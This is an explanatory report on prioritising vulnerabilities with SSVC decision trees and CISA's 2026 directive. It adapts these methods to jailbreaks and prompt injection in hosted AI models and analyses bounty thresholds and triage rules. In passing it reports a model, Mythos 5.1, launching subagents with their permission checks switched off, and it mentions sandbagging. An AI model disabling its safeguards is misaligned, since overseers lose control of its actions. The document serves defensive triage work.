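Even an accurate severity grade doesn't set a deadline for acting on it. A decision tree skips the grade. The analyst answers a series of questions, and the answers select a branch that ends in an instruction (a leaf) such as "fix this within 14 days". The Software Engineering Institute introduced SSVC, a decision-tree method, a year after its researchers criticised the arithmetic of CVSS. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used a small tree of this kind to set patching deadlines for federal agencies.

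### Why the output is an action

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019), the first SSVC paper, states that "Decisions are not numbers." Some numbers lead straight to a decision, as when parents take a child with a temperature of 40.5°C to the hospital. CVSS scores don't, because the standard gives no clear advice on what to do at a given score. They are also too imprecise for sharp cut-offs. The designers of CVSS aimed for accuracy within half a point, so if the errors follow a bell curve, a flaw that scores 8.9 (High) has about a 40% chance of really being Critical.

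The researchers set six requirements for a replacement. It had to output decisions and be able to give different groups different recommendations. Its inputs and outputs had to be qualitative. The reasoning behind the method had to be open to inspection, and an interested non-expert had to be able to understand why a flaw got its result. They compared regression, neural networks, formal logic and several other methods against these requirements, and only small decision trees met all six.

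Two of the six requirements rule out most numerical methods, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers excluded numbers because good data on vulnerabilities was scarce and people disagreed about how to measure them. That reason applies less where good data on attacks exists. They also said they were looking for an adequate method, not the best one, and called their trees hypotheses to test.

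People write SSVC decision trees by hand, by agreeing on what they would do in each situation. Each leaf therefore records a judgement about priorities, not a prediction as in machine learning, where a computer fits the tree to data.

### Separate trees for suppliers and deployers

A software company writing a patch faces a different decision from a hospital installing it. Version 2 of SSVC, described in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021), therefore has separate trees for suppliers and deployers. The supplier decides about each affected product, and the deployer decides about each installation. Both trees have four outcomes.

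| Outcome | Supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | Does not work on a patch for now | Does nothing for now |
| Scheduled | Writes the fix during regular maintenance | Acts during regular maintenance |
| Out-of-cycle | Takes staff from other projects and releases the fix when it is ready | Acts at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary |
| Immediate | Uses all available resources, perhaps from other parts of the organisation | Puts all resources into the fix and pauses normal operations if necessary |

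The questions cover four subjects. The first is exploitation, which can be "none", "proof of concept" (a method of attack is public, well known or on sale in closed forums) or "active" (there is reliable evidence of real attacks). The answer describes only the present. The second is exposure, or how easily outsiders can reach the vulnerable system.

The third subject is whether attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. They can't if any step needs a person's attention for each target. The last subject is impact, which covers technical impact, harm to people and harm to the organisation's work. Technical impact is "total" if the attacker gains full control of the software or can read everything on the system, and "partial" otherwise.

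None of the questions has "unknown" as an answer. An analyst who doesn't know the answer has to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. An "unknown" branch would still have to lead to an outcome, so whoever drew it would be making an assumption that later users couldn't see.

### One flaw at three moments

CISA (2022) published its own version of SSVC with a complete tree of 36 combinations. The tree's outcomes are Track (fix on the normal schedule), Track* (the same, but watch more closely), Attend (fix sooner than normal and involve supervisors) and Act (fix as soon as possible and involve leadership).

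The web server flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all the server's data has a CVSS base score of 7.5. Nobody has published an exploit yet, so exploitation is "none". An attacker needs no login and no help from a user, so the attack is automatable. The flaw exposes everything on the system, so its technical impact is total. If the server supports essential work at two agencies and a breach could bankrupt several people, the impact on mission and public well-being is medium in CISA's scheme, and the branch ends at Track.

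A month later a researcher publishes working exploit code, and the outcome changes to Track*. It changes to Act when criminals start using the code. The table shows the outcomes for this flaw and two others from the earlier CVSS comparison, assuming a medium impact on mission and well-being for all three.

| What the flaw allows | CVSS base score | No public exploit | Public exploit | Active attacks |
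|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can read all the data | 7.5 | Track | Track* | Act |
| Someone with an ordinary account can take the machine over | 7.8 | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Anyone on the internet can read a small part of the data | 5.3 | Track | Track | Attend |

All three flaws start at the same priority, although their CVSS base scores range from 5.3 to 7.8. When attacks begin, the flaw with the highest score becomes less urgent than the first flaw, because exploiting it requires an account, which usually prevents automation.

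All four combinations that lead to Act include active exploitation. A flaw that could kill many people but that nobody has exploited yet gets Attend at most. CISA could have assigned different outcomes without changing the tree's structure.

### Sixteen combinations and five deadlines

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which civilian federal agencies must follow. One stated reason for it is that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. Jonathan Spring, who was lead author on both SSVC papers, is now a senior technical adviser at CISA and co-wrote the blog post explaining the directive.

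Agencies answer four yes-or-no questions: whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from the team at the Software Engineering Institute that maintains SSVC, lists all sixteen combinations of answers.

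| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not exposed, not in KEV** | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Exposed, not in KEV** | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| **Not exposed, in KEV** | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| **Exposed, in KEV** | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

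"Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until it next upgrades or rebuilds the machine. Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Any three bad answers are enough for a three-day deadline, so a flaw that attackers can't automate may still qualify. According to the security company Tenable, attackers can't automate 61% of exploited flaws.

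No system that adds up points could reproduce this table. On a machine that outsiders can't reach, a KEV flaw gets 14 days even if the other answers are all good, while an automatable flaw that gives total control and isn't in KEV gets 60. KEV status would therefore need more points than automation and total control together. On a machine that's on the internet, the KEV flaw still gets 14 days but the other gets 3, so the order reverses. Exposure would add the same points to both flaws, so it couldn't change which ranks higher. The reversal makes sense because someone with an automated exploit can attack every vulnerable machine on the internet, but has to break into a network first to reach the machines inside it.

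The directive replaces two older ones. Directive 19-02, from 2019, covered systems reachable from the internet. Directive 22-01, from 2021, created the KEV catalogue and gave agencies two weeks to fix newer flaws in it and six months to fix older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). These deadlines were the same for an isolated test machine and a public server. CISA now publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every catalogued software vulnerability, so each agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed.

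CISA tried the table on one large agency's vulnerabilities. Only 1% fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. This is only one agency's result, and even 1% may be a lot of work, since an agency with a million open vulnerabilities would have 10,000 to fix in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Tenable's data partly supports his expectation that these deadlines will be frequent, since 83% of the exploited flaws it examined give an attacker total control. If such a flaw is in the KEV catalogue and on an exposed machine, the agency has three days to fix it and must also do a forensic check. Tenable sells software for complying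 with the directive, so it has a reason to stress how demanding the directive is.

FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, confirms that agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. It made its own new rules for cloud providers compulsory from the same day. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary, so analysts have a default answer when they don't know.

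A deadline can also change after it is set, if the facts change. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the example of taking a system off the internet. This extends the deadline from 3 days to 60 for an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the KEV catalogue. Adding the flaw to the catalogue would return the deadline to 3 days.

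### What the questions become for a model

A company that hosts its own model is both supplier and deployer, because it has to create a fix and deploy it. The directive's deadlines are for deployers and assume that a patch already exists. The law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's guidance doesn't deal with flaws that have no patch. Three days may be enough to block a prompt pattern, but the new classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report took about two and a half weeks. The leaves of a developer's tree should therefore specify a remedy as well as a deadline.

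The four subjects carry over with some changes.

| Subject | Ordinary software | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Is there a public exploit, or are attacks under way? | Is the technique public or for sale, or does it appear in the developer's own traffic? |
| Exposure | Can outsiders reach the machine? | Which users can reach the affected version: everyone, verified customers, selected organisations or only staff? |
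| Automation | Can attackers automate the first four steps of an attack? | Can a script apply the technique to new requests without a person adjusting each prompt? |
| Impact | Does the attacker gain partial or total control? | What harmful work does the technique make possible that other tools don't? |

Exploitation is in one respect easier to check for when a model is hosted, because the developer can search its own logs for a technique. A company whose software runs on customers' computers depends largely on others to notice attacks. The model developer can also do its own forensic triage by finding out which accounts used a jailbreak before the fix and what they obtained. Under CISA's guidance, agencies collect evidence before they install the patch. A developer has a similar reason to save the relevant conversations before it blocks a pattern and attackers change their wording. A search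 that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a match, though, because the same technique can be phrased in many ways.

The question about exposure needs more than two possible answers. For a model that anyone can use, the answer is always yes, so the question doesn't separate one flaw from another. More categories would make it useful to a company like Anthropic, since far fewer people can use a jailbreak that works only on Mythos than one that works on Fable. But Mythos also has fewer safeguards, and an attacker who gets into an approved organisation's account may gain more, so low exposure alone shouldn't be enough to defer a fix.

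The automation question is harder to apply to AI models. Attackers don't have to search for targets, because a hosted model has a public address. The obstacles are usage limits, identity checks, account bans and the skill the prompt requires. Under CISA's guide, one effective barrier is enough for a no, but human skill is an unreliable barrier because an attacker can have another language model rewrite a prompt until it works. The question also matters less when a single success would be catastrophic, as with instructions for a biological weapon. A tree can leave out the question on that branch, whereas an additive scale like CJS would still give the jailbreak fewer points for being laborious to use.

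CISA's scale for public well-being is a better starting point than whether a flaw allows a universal jailbreak, which might seem the closest equivalent of total control. Such a jailbreak of a weak model may give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. CISA's scale runs from minimal harm through material harm, such as injuries or bankruptcies, to irreversible harm, such as multiple deaths. A developer would still have to judge how much of that harm the model adds.

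The answer to one question can change a deadline by weeks, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 shows. Suppose that no attacker was using the jailbreak. Everyone could reach the model, and the technique unlocked little that weaker models couldn't do, so its impact would count as partial. CISA's table would then allow 14 days if the technique was automatable and 60 if it wasn't. Anthropic's new classifier would have arrived a few days after the 14-day deadline but well before the 60-day one.

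The developer also has to keep the tree small. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* describes an early deployer tree with 225 combinations of answers and only four outcomes. Analysts were collecting details that made no difference to the result. The guidance now suggests reconsidering a four-outcome tree once it reaches about 60 combinations. Three answers each for exploitation, exposure and impact, plus a yes or no for automation, would make 54. One more yes-or-no question would double that to 108.

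A developer can also use the tree more than once for the same flaw. Spring and colleagues point out that a temporary measure can change one of the answers and so lower the priority of further work. With an AI model, the developer might decide on the first pass to deploy a pattern block within hours. If the block works and the technique stops appearing in the logs, the developer might decide on a second pass that the new classifier can wait for the next scheduled update.

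### Existing attempts for AI

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement on machine learning for Microsoft's standard triage rules. Microsoft's security response centre later announced a separate classification for flaws in AI systems in a post, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (anpaverd, 2023). The classification works much like a shallow tree, in which the type of flaw and one or two facts about its effects lead to a severity level but not to a deadline.

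One type is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has planted, for example in a document that a user asks it to summarise. In late 2024, Microsoft rated an injection Critical if it let an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without that user doing anything, and Important if the user had to click on something. Poisoned training data was Critical if the model's output reached other people and Low if it reached only the attacker. Tricks that made a model reveal its hidden instructions were out of scope.

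These rules are clear because they rely on a familiar idea from software security, the boundary between one user and another. Most jailbreaks don't cross that boundary. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent uses only their own account and doesn't steal anyone's data. Microsoft called manipulated output of this kind a "content-related issue", gave it no severity level and assessed it separately under its principles for responsible AI. A developer could use this classification for attacks on its customers, but it would need a separate decision tree for misuse by those customers.

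*AI/LLM Triage* (2025), a decision tree in a third-party software package for SSVC, does cover jailbreaks. Its first question is the usual one about exploitation. The second is whether the problem concerns the deployer, the application or the user, and the third is what type of attack it is. The 33 branches end in actions such as monitoring, filtering prompts, adjusting the guardrails, retraining the model or acting immediately.

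Linking actions to flaws in this way is useful, but the tree has no question about what an attack makes possible. If attackers are actively using an "alignment bypass" against an application, the action is to adjust the guardrails with medium priority, whether the bypass produces rude jokes or help with a biological weapon. The categories also overlap, so an analyst could reasonably describe the same jailbreak as "prompt manipulation" by a user, which calls for immediate action.

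### Easy to explain, but coarse

A tree's main advantage is that people can check and dispute its results. Someone who thinks a deadline is wrong can point to the answer or leaf they disagree with. CERT/CC recommends drafting trees as numbered rows because it is easy to say "I'm unsure about row 16". This format also makes mistakes easier to find. For example, Tenable's guide to the directive puts every KEV flaw that gives total control in the three-day group, but the directive's table allows 14 days if the machine isn't exposed and the attack isn't automatable.

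Trees are also quick to use, especially when one organisation can answer most of the questions for everyone, as CISA does. No equivalent service covers every jailbreak, so a model developer would have to answer all four questions itself.

Decision trees avoid the false precision of decimal scores, but the underlying uncertainty remains. An analyst who is 60% sure that a flaw is automatable still has to answer yes or no. For an exposed flaw that gives total control but isn't in KEV, that answer determines whether the deadline is 14 days or 3. A score of 8.9 that might really be 9.0 has the same problem, but a reader can see that it is close to the cutoff. A developer using a tree can keep that information by recording how confident the analyst was in each answer. Whether different analysts tend to give the same answers is a separate question that needs data.

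Coarse categories also produce many ties. At the agency that CISA examined, well over half of all vulnerabilities ended up in the same group. Spring and colleagues accept this and say that a team can fix equal-priority flaws in any convenient order. They argue that CVSS offers no real alternative, because in practice its scores are off by 1.5 to 2.5 points, which makes the order within a category close to random. This reply is fair for flaws that can wait, but it helps less when ten jailbreaks all require immediate action and the developer has staff for three. The developer then needs a second way to rank them, such as expected harm per day of work.

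The leaves also contain policy choices that look like technical results. Spring and colleagues wrote theirs for organisations with a moderate tolerance for risk, and they encourage others to change them. A team that worries more about breaking its systems than about attacks can lower the priorities throughout the tree without changing any of its questions. Two AI developers could therefore both say that they use SSVC, give the same answers about a jailbreak and fix it weeks apart. Outsiders can judge these choices only if the developer publishes its leaves, preferably before it receives a report they apply to. CISA published all sixteen of its leaves, so anyone can object to the one that lets an agency wait until the next upgrade to fix a flaw that gives an attacker total control of an internal machine.

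## What goes wrong when every condition must be met?

Under CISA's directive, a flaw can get the shortest deadline with bad answers to three of the four questions. A developer might want a stricter rule for AI models, under which a jailbreak is an emergency only if it gives attackers something new, works reliably, is easy to obtain and has already turned up in real misuse. Each condition is reasonable and the rule is easy to explain, but it leaves many dangerous flaws in the queue, because analysts make mistakes and a flaw can be dangerous without meeting every condition.

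### Three ways to combine conditions

A conjunctive rule triggers action only if a flaw meets every condition, while a disjunctive rule triggers action if the flaw meets any of them. A compensatory rule, such as CVSS or CJS, combines the conditions into a score, so a high rating on one can offset a low rating on another.

The terms come from research on human decisions. Psychologists often modelled a clinician's diagnosis as a weighted sum of facts about the patient, which is a compensatory rule. In 1970 Hillel Einhorn showed that conjunctive and disjunctive models fitted some decisions better. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) describes the conjunctive model as a "multiple cut-off" strategy, because each fact has its own minimum and exceeding one minimum doesn't make up for missing another. Employers use such rules to narrow down job applications,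 and a triage queue is similar because it also has many cases and little time for each.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a jailbreak really does meet all four conditions, and analysts recognise each one 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake on one condition doesn't make a mistake on another more likely, the chance that they recognise all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

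The developer therefore treats about 66% of these jailbreaks as emergencies and leaves the other third waiting. If analysts recognise each condition only 80% of the time, the share treated as emergencies falls to 41%. Adding conditions also lowers the share. With eight conditions, analysts who recognise each one 90% of the time would catch only 43% of these jailbreaks.

A disjunctive rule, which requires only one of the four conditions to be met, has the opposite weakness of producing more false alarms. Suppose a flaw meets none of the conditions, but analysts independently misjudge each one as met 10% of the time. They get all four right 66% of the time and raise a false alarm the other 34%. Under the conjunctive rule, a false alarm requires all four mistakes, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

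In practice, errors are rarely independent. Analysts often answer all four questions from the same report, so a badly written report may cause them to get several answers wrong together. In the extreme case, where they get either everything right or everything wrong, the conjunctive rule catches 90% of the jailbreaks that meet all four conditions, and the disjunctive rule's false alarm rate falls to 10%. In a milder case, where 5% of reports are so poor that analysts miss all four conditions and the remaining errors are independent, the conjunctive rule catches 77%. If mistakes never coincide, it catches only 60%.

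Correlated errors help a rule that requires every condition to be met, because the same number of mistakes affects fewer flaws. They hurt a rule that requires only one, because its main advantage is that one check can catch what another missed. The second rule overlooks one in 10,000 jailbreaks that meet all four conditions if errors are independent, but one in ten if they are fully correlated.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Anthropic's automated filters. They averaged the scores of a separate classifier and a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. This combination made more independent errors and blocked more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers. A developer who wants a second opinion on a jailbreak should likewise get it from someone who runs new tests, since another analyst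 reading the same report may repeat the first analyst's mistakes.

### When nobody knows the answer

Sometimes analysts have no evidence about a condition. On the day a jailbreak is reported, nobody has searched the logs for it, so nobody knows whether attackers are using it. Many teams would record that as a no. If evidence exists for each condition 80% of the time, independently, and every gap counts as a no, a rule that requires all four conditions catches at most 41% of the flaws that meet them, even if analysts never misread the evidence they have.

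OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the ability to measure a danger one of its conditions. The company closely tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to enabling it.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
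- Net new: people couldn't cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in a lower tier, the Research Categories. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant information is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These barriers are a better reason for giving the risk lower priority, since being hard to measure doesn't make a danger smaller.

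The lower tier limits the damage from the strict rule, because OpenAI still researches these risks, tests whether its models refuse dangerous nuclear requests, and lists stronger safeguards as a possible response. A triage rule that sorts flaws only into emergencies and an ordinary queue has no such middle tier.

### Conditions that become true too late

A condition such as "attackers are already using it" is met only after an attack has begun. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If a jailbreak helps criminals write fraudulent emails, the first hundred may reveal the pattern, and a fix can prevent the next ten thousand. If it helps someone make a biological weapon, the first successful use may do nearly all the harm, and the share that a remedy can still prevent, *r* in the cost rule, would be close to zero.

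The developer may also learn of misuse late and from outsiders. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. A developer who waits for such evidence may not get it until a journalist interviews a former member.

### A near miss can outweigh an extreme value

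Suppose a developer declares an emergency only if the potential loss is at least $10 million and the probability of misuse is at least 1%. A flaw that just meets both conditions has an expected loss of $100,000. Another flaw could cause $5 billion of damage with a probability of 0.9%. Its expected loss is $45 million, 450 times as much, yet it goes into the ordinary queue. Under a compensatory score, which lets a large potential loss offset a low probability, the difference between 0.9% and 1% would hardly matter.

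Minimum standards for reproducibility can have the same effect. In the public bounty programme for safety flaws that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, a report that planted text can hijack someone's AI agent qualifies only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, but it would hijack about a thousand agents if 10,000 read the text. If an attacker can keep trying against one target, 22 independent attempts at 10% each give a 90% chance of at least one success.

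Measuring the success rate adds another source of error. If an attack works exactly half the time and a tester tries it ten times, the tester has a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. Developers need some protection against flukes, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Anthropic requires bounty reports to be detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the issue. Developers could also ask for the number of attempts and successes, which would reveal flukes without ruling out an attack that is unreliable but dangerous.

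Bounties for universal jailbreaks often set an even stricter condition. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), participants tried to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model trained without harmlessness safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with over 30 on the easiest, so the hardest question alone would have ruled out nearly all of them. When a bounty pays only for a complete set, the result can depend mostly on how difficult the hardest question is.

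The number of questions matters too. If a technique has an 80% chance of succeeding on each question, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten questions in a ten-question test and a 33% chance of succeeding on all five in a five-question test. OpenAI's biology bounty used ten questions for GPT-5 and five for GPT-5.5, so such a technique would be about three times as likely to count as universal for GPT-5.5, even if the two models were equally well protected.

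Narrow jailbreaks can have serious consequences, as universal ones can. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that an alleged narrow jailbreak led to the government order that took Fable 5 offline. The order isn't proof that the jailbreak was dangerous, but a developer whose queue included only universal jailbreaks would have been unprepared for the order.

### What a risk matrix loses

A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other, and a risk's cell sets its priority. To reach the top cell, a risk must meet two conditions, one for probability and one for severity. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox concluded from a mathematical analysis that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and it can give the smaller of two risks the higher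 rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples of such a reversal, involving fuel leaks and a matrix from a US military standard.

Even a four-cell matrix can produce these reversals. Suppose probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, with a boundary at 0.5. A flaw rates High if both are above the boundary, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is.

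| Flaw | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| B | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Medium |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| D | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Flaw B is rated lower than A despite having nearly twice the expected loss, and C is rated lower than D despite having more than twice the expected loss. For both C and D, probability and loss add up to 0.75. If that were true of every flaw in a queue, every Low flaw would have an expected loss above 0.125 and every Medium flaw would have 0.125 or less. The matrix would then get every comparison between the two groups wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

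According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox called matrices "worse than useless" when probability falls as severity rises, and this pattern is common because many organisations face frequent small problems and rare large ones. AI developers probably do too, since far more people want a model to write something rude than want to build a weapon. Smaller cells would reduce the errors but not remove them. SSVC trees also sort flaws into cells, but their designers can choose the action for each cell separately and correct any reversal they notice.

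### Two minor flaws can make a serious one

If one jailbreak works on six of ten dangerous questions and another works on the remaining four, neither is universal, but an attacker who knows both gets all ten answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore also counted all of each participant's reports together. Even then, no participant got more than six answers as detailed as the unguarded model's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get all ten answers and $10,000 to the first team that got them with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but listed no fixed award for using several prompts, only smaller discretionary awards for "partial wins". In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the top prize to $50,000 and again left awards for partial wins to its discretion. Researchers with two partial jailbreaks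 can't know whether OpenAI will pay for them, and if they don't report them, OpenAI may not learn of either.

Agentic failures can combine as well. Suppose planted text can make an agent start an extra task, but the agent's permission checks stop it from doing any damage. That flaw might not count as urgent on its own. Launching subagents with their permission checks switched off, as Mythos 5.1 did, might not either. But if one model had both flaws, an attacker's instructions could reach a subagent that had no permission checks to stop it from carrying them out.

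In *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*, Verma and Hindman (2026), who work for a security vendor, describe two flaws in ordinary software. One, in IBM's web server, could let an attacker into a network, and the other, in the Windows login system, could then let the attacker spread through it. They write that CISA's directive would defer both. They seem to be wrong about the web server, because the directive allows at most 14 days to fix a flaw that gives an attacker total control of an exposed machine. But the Windows flaw might wait until the next upgrade, although it could let an attacker spread from one server to the whole organisation.

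Any rule that assesses flaws separately can miss such combinations. Rules that require every condition to be met are especially prone to this because one flaw may supply the condition the other lacks.

### Arguing a finding over the line

When a small difference decides whether a report counts, people have a reason to tailor the report to the threshold. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring method. Some reworded the questions until they looked harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. The researchers believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, so the nine reports with more than six answers may overstate the danger.

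Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria and have reason to understate them, because a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Both report flaws to these companies, so they have a stake in the dispute, but the incentive is real. A rule that requires every condition to be met favours the company, which only has to cast doubt on one condition, while the researcher has to establish all of them. A rule that requires only one condition would favour the researcher instead.

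### When a strict rule is the right one

Conjunctive rules make sense when false alarms do a lot of harm. According to Ogilvie, Einhorn showed this for decisions in general. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, of which ten meet all four conditions, 90 meet exactly three and 900 meet none. If analysts judge each condition correctly 90% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no, a conjunctive rule produces about 13 emergencies, of which six or seven are genuine. A team that can handle 15 emergencies can deal with all of them. A disjunctive rule would produce about 410, and the team could easily miss the genuine ones.

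Requiring a condition is also correct if harm is impossible without it, which is why CJS stops at zero capability gain. "Already exploited" isn't such a condition, because a flaw nobody has used yet can still cause harm later.

Sharma and colleagues defend the focus on universal jailbreaks with a similar argument. A non-expert who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed instructions for nearly every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that fails on several steps may be almost useless to them. The researchers illustrate this with a model in which the steps are independent and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each one, and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers are any use, the chance of completing a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

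This figure depends on the attacker having no other source of help. An attacker who can fill any two gaps with a textbook or a knowledgeable friend has a 17% chance. The steps aren't independent either, since a technique that gets past the safeguards on one chemistry question will often work on the next. The argument is therefore strongest for long processes carried out by isolated beginners and weak for cyberattacks, where a single answer may be enough.

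Strict rules are also predictable. Researchers can work out beforehand whether a finding will qualify, and engineers know that emergencies won't interrupt other work every day. This predictability depends on the developer publishing the conditions and applying them consistently.

### Repairing the rule

One fix is to treat unknown answers as the worst case, as FedRAMP does for automation. OpenAI has a similar rule for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. If testers can't correct for this, they may use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. But if every unknown counts as a yes, a vague report can become an emergency, and researchers may benefit from leaving out details. A time limit reduces this problem. The developer could count an unknown as a yes for two days while it blocks the prompt pattern and has someone find the answer.

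Another repair is to require only some of the conditions, known as a *k*-of-*n* rule. The table assumes independent errors.

| Conditions required | Flaws meeting all four caught, at 90% accuracy | The same, at 80% accuracy | False alarms for flaws meeting none, at 10% per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 66% | 41% | 0.01% |
| At least three | 95% | 82% | 0.4% |
| At least two | 99.6% | 97% | 5% |
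| Any one | 99.99% | 99.8% | 34% |

Requiring three of the four conditions instead of all four greatly reduces the number of missed flaws and causes few false alarms among flaws that meet none. In the queue of 1,000 reports, the looser rule would catch nine or ten of the ten most serious flaws, but it would also produce about 81 emergencies, 68 of them flaws that meet exactly three conditions. The percentages don't show how dangerous these flaws are, so the developer has to examine some of them. If they are nearly as dangerous as flaws that meet all four, the developer has been understaffing its response, but if they can safely wait, the looser rule would overwhelm the team.

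Cunningham and colleagues use a *k*-of-*n* rule for jailbreaks, calling one "high-risk" if it answers more than five of eight test questions with at least half the score of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks of an older filter, four of which answered all eight questions. They found five for a newer two-stage filter, but none of these was a universal jailbreak, one that answers every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the newer filter, with substantial effort and automated tools. In this case, the partial successes were a useful warning that a count of universal jailbreaks alone would have missed.

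A *k*-of-*n* rule still has a sharp boundary and gives every condition equal weight. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, a paper on modelling decisions that uses cancer diagnosis as an example, softens the boundary by making one outcome more likely, but not certain, when the criteria are met. A developer could use the same idea by sending borderline flaws to a second analyst.

Overrides deal with extreme values. Under CJS, reviewers can raise the grade of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough. OpenAI's framework has something similar to overrides in its definitions of Critical, the highest level of danger. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*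 (2026), GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at that level because it met the first condition. If the definition had required both abilities, OpenAI would have had to establish the second as well. Each override adds another chance of a false alarm, so a developer should reserve them for harm severe enough to justify action even at a low probability.

The remaining fix is to replace the single threshold with several. CISA's directive does this with deadlines, and Sharma and colleagues did it with payments that rose with each additional question answered. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 also rewarded partial success. Four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels to its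 safety framework, alongside the existing critical levels.

A developer could require more conditions for more disruptive remedies. Two might be enough to block a prompt pattern, three to rush out a new classifier and all four to withdraw the model. The developer could override these thresholds for flaws involving mass-casualty weapons. If a new jailbreak gives attackers something they didn't already have and is already public, the developer would block the pattern that day, before anyone knows how reliably it works. If tests then show that it works on most attempts, the developer would start work on the classifier without waiting for the first attack.

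## How do exploit likelihood models work?

To fix flaws before they are attacked, a developer needs to know which ones attackers are likely to use next. For ordinary software, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) provides a free daily estimate of how likely each flaw is to be exploited. EPSS uses a statistical model fitted to records of past attacks, whereas CVSS weights and SSVC branches come from expert judgement.

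### What counts as exploitation

EPSS estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It covers only flaws with a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the main public catalogue of security flaws. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*).

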